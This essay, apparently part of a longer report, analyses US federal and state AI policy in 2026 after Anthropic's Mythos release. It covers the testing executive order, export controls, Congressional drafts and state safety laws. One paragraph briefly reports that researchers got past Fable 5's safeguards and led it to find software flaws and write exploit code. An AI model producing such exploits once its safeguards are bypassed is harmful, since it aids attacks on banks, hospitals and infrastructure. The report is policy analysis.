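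Officials talked mostly about hacking. A week before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). On an April call with several of the same people, possibly the same conversation, Vance warned that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants might face attacks that local governments could not handle. The Wall Street Journal reported the call in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, which the website SarkariForms reposted. Three days after the release, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then Federal Reserve chair, hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, GZERO Media reported.

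The White House also had to deal with Anthropic while in a dispute with it. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Officials still met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that they later asked the company not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic had wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer.

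On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their powerful models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted to go further. He compared the coming system to the approval of new drugs and said companies should release risky models "after they've been proven safe". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied publicly that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

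Some officials and congressional aides feared that the White House was overreacting. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in late March, complained on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He did not think it was one, as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defences.

### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, with technology executives present. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly indicated that he would not object. But he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in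 practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump, who postponed the signing and told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

One of Axios's sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Other objections were about who would be in charge. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests, and some people in the industry asked why the Treasury should lead on fixing security flaws. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the work was going.

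Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised version in private and without notice. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that advanced AI strengthens the country but also raises "new national security considerations". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". The government could therefore get access to a model like Mythos before even a limited release.

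The cut from 90 days to 30 was a concession to the order's critics. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the May draft already contained the ban on using the order to create compulsory licensing, so that ban was not a concession. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it said that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

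Mehta and Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, concluded that Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach" of the administration. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they noted that the main developers had already agreed to early testing by CAISI. Their case was strong on 2 June but weaker ten days later.

### The export controls

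On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, went to the public. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

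The department's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of the public explanation comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same.

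Amazon had raised its concerns with Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, who left the White House soon afterwards, later told the podcast *Law, disrupted* that the government had felt "caught by surprise" and wanted time to secure critical systems such as power plants.

Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic complied with the directive but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a law with clear procedures. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were just extreme about national security.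 Gary Marcus, who had declared victory after GPT-5's release, thought the directive made little sense for a government that wanted to stay ahead of China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that others had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had itself advertised the danger of its models.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the risks that the models would reach the wrong hands. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government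 earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about ways to bypass its safeguards.

The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed to release it in stages. Sacks responded that Trump had been right a year earlier to put innovation first, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

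An order that ruled out licensing had led, within a month, to something close to licensing. Lawfare titled an October analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework.

### What the change suggests about 2025

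The order came about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the export controls came less than two weeks after the order. The same president had spent more than a year removing constraints on AI. The speed of the shift is good evidence that a new capability can change policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the shift to "breakneck advances" that had forced even committed deregulators to accept exceptions. Platformer's writer, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, named Mythos as the cause.

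If visible progress made officials act in 2026, a belief that progress had stalled could have made them wait in 2025. The best evidence for such a delay is that the administration was slow to carry out its own plan. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that the government lead in evaluating national security risks in frontier models. Few details followed on how it would do so, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. GPT-5 came out within weeks of the plan, and Sacks and Krishnan, who had produced the plan, soon publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was near. Nine months later, Mythos surprised the government. Anthropic had used the model internally for about a month before officials knew of it, as AI safety advocate Dave Kasten noted in a quote in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If officials had expected a model like Mythos, they would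 have had more reason to arrange earlier access.

However, officials were already sceptical about safety testing before the disappointment over GPT-5. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. When Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". These attitudes are enough to explain why testing was a low priority that autumn. Agencies are also often slow to carry out plans, whatever they believe about the technology.

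The order's scope is further evidence against a general change of mind about how fast AI was advancing. The classified tests measure only hacking ability. Officials who thought AI as a whole was advancing dangerously fast would probably also have wanted tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, as Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed. The White House was reacting to a tool that could already threaten banks and water plants. Someone who believed AI would never improve beyond Mythos would still have had reason to support most of the order.

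This limits what one can infer about 2025. Mythos gave officials a specific threat and a list of systems to protect. GPT-5's poor reception in August 2025 did not show that those systems were safe, and no testing order was under way that it could have stopped. A specific threat can therefore lead officials to act even if a disappointing product does little to dissuade them. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if officials had received an equally specific warning in late 2025 and set it aside because they thought AI had levelled off.

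Other pressures pushed the White House towards testing. Sacks had left his post shortly before the Mythos announcement, which removed the main opponent of regulation from daily policymaking, although he could still reach Trump by phone. In May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to test and approve powerful models before their release. A poll that month found that 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing, but the exact figure deserves some caution because the poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. These pressures may explain why Trump signed the order in June after rejecting it in May, but Mythos better explains why the White House began drafting it in the spring.

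The government's feud with Anthropic makes it harder to tell how much the models' capabilities drove the policy. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos at hacking, according to Kahn, but the government did not scrutinise its distribution as closely. If capability alone had mattered, officials should have treated the two models alike. The later request to OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic drove the whole policy, though that hostility may have made the June directive harsher.

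The main changes in 2026 also came through the executive branch, where a few alarmed officials could act without a vote. That makes 2026 a reasonable comparison for Trump's December 2025 order but a poor one for the decisions in California and New York, because a model that frightens the Treasury Secretary in a private briefing may not affect state legislators.

### Sacks and Krishnan after Mythos

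Mythos did not persuade Sacks or Krishnan to support licensing. In August, Sacks attacked any new regulator as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Kahn countered that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that some of China's AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than those in the United States.

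In the same exchange, Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Eight months earlier, Sacks had compared a chatbot to a better web search. His public description of the technology had changed a great deal, but his views on regulation and preemption had not.

Krishnan conceded more, calling it "perfectly reasonable" for the government to see a dangerous model a few days before potential attackers did, but he rejected a system in which companies needed lawyers and months of approval. As warnings, he cited the Food and Drug Administration and nuclear power, where regulators had approved hardly any reactors for decades. He preferred a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the industry to set its own standards through a body that Krishnan compared to the one that rates Hollywood films.

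He also denied that the administration had reversed itself, arguing that the Action Plan had already recognised the risks. The plan did recognise them, but the government did not withdraw models from the market in 2025. Both men objected to licensing mainly because of bureaucracy and competition with China. Improvements in models don't weaken either objection, and may strengthen the one about China.

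### Whether legislation moved too

The most direct response in Congress was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to join him, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

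In 2025, Transformer's forecast implied that belief that AI progress had stalled would make preemption easier. Trahan had supported stricter oversight, and evidence of rapid progress led her to accept preemption in return for federal rules. Kevin Kiley had reasoned similarly at the September 2025 hearing.

The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bullock found some of its wording almost identical to SB 53's. It would add two things that California lacks. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the quality of the published documents, so a company could no longer comply by publishing a few general paragraphs, as Bullock says xAI does in California. Federally licensed independent auditors would also regularly check whether a company's precautions were adequate. CAISI, as a separate agency with $100 million a year,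 would supervise the auditors. It is less clear what would happen if an auditor found the precautions inadequate, because the draft penalises a company for not hiring an auditor but may not require it to follow the auditor's advice.

In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That would suspend SB 53, the RAISE Act and similar laws. Bullock expects courts to also consider what a law does in practice. The Supreme Court did this when California banned the sale of meat from mistreated pigs, treating the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to make. By the same reasoning, a state rule on what chatbots may say to children could count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock called the federal rules the best yet proposed, but thought the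 draft would do more harm than good unless its preemption were narrower.

The states had meanwhile continued to pass and propose laws of their own.

| Measure | Latest known status | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them |
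| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Required |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill, not close to approval in June 2026 | Required |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill, at an early stage in June 2026 | Optional, but developers would disclose whether they use them |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in July 2026 | Required, by federally licensed auditors |

The Illinois law, passed in 2026, includes a provision that legislators had dropped in both California and New York. Greater alarm about AI may have helped it pass, but the industry's interests had also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, and OpenAI wanted Congress to build federal rules on state measures like it, according to Semafor. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption". Companies that expected to face state rules anyway had good reason to help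 shape them.

The resemblance between the state bills has a simpler explanation. CSIS found that modest bills, which mostly require what leading companies already do, had become law, while stricter ones had failed. A legislator could borrow from SB 53 because it had passed and companies could accept it, without having any view on how fast AI was moving. California's success had less influence on Michigan's bill, which was already before the legislature in July 2025. Bullock doubts that audits will work well in Illinois, where companies will pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

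The administration had changed its attitude to testing frontier models and now took one danger from them seriously, but it still wanted to override state AI laws. By the time of the June order, the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

Federal legislation moved slowly despite the alarm. When Semafor asked in early June whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the midterm elections, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley did not want to give AI companies a victory. House Democrats' AI commission also opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

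In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach existing systems. Unlike the bill's central ban, SB 53 lets companies build such systems if they disclose how they manage the risks. The ban also depends much more than SB 53 on expectations of progress, since there is little point in urgently banning superintelligence unless someone might soon build it.

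In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The wider bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a ban.

Amodei published another proposal in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is based on the premise that AI is already speeding up its own development, and no provision of SB 53 depends on that premise. Amodei's plan was an outline for legislation, not a bill, and he opposed a general pause. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according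 to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), the same charge he had made against Anthropic in 2025.
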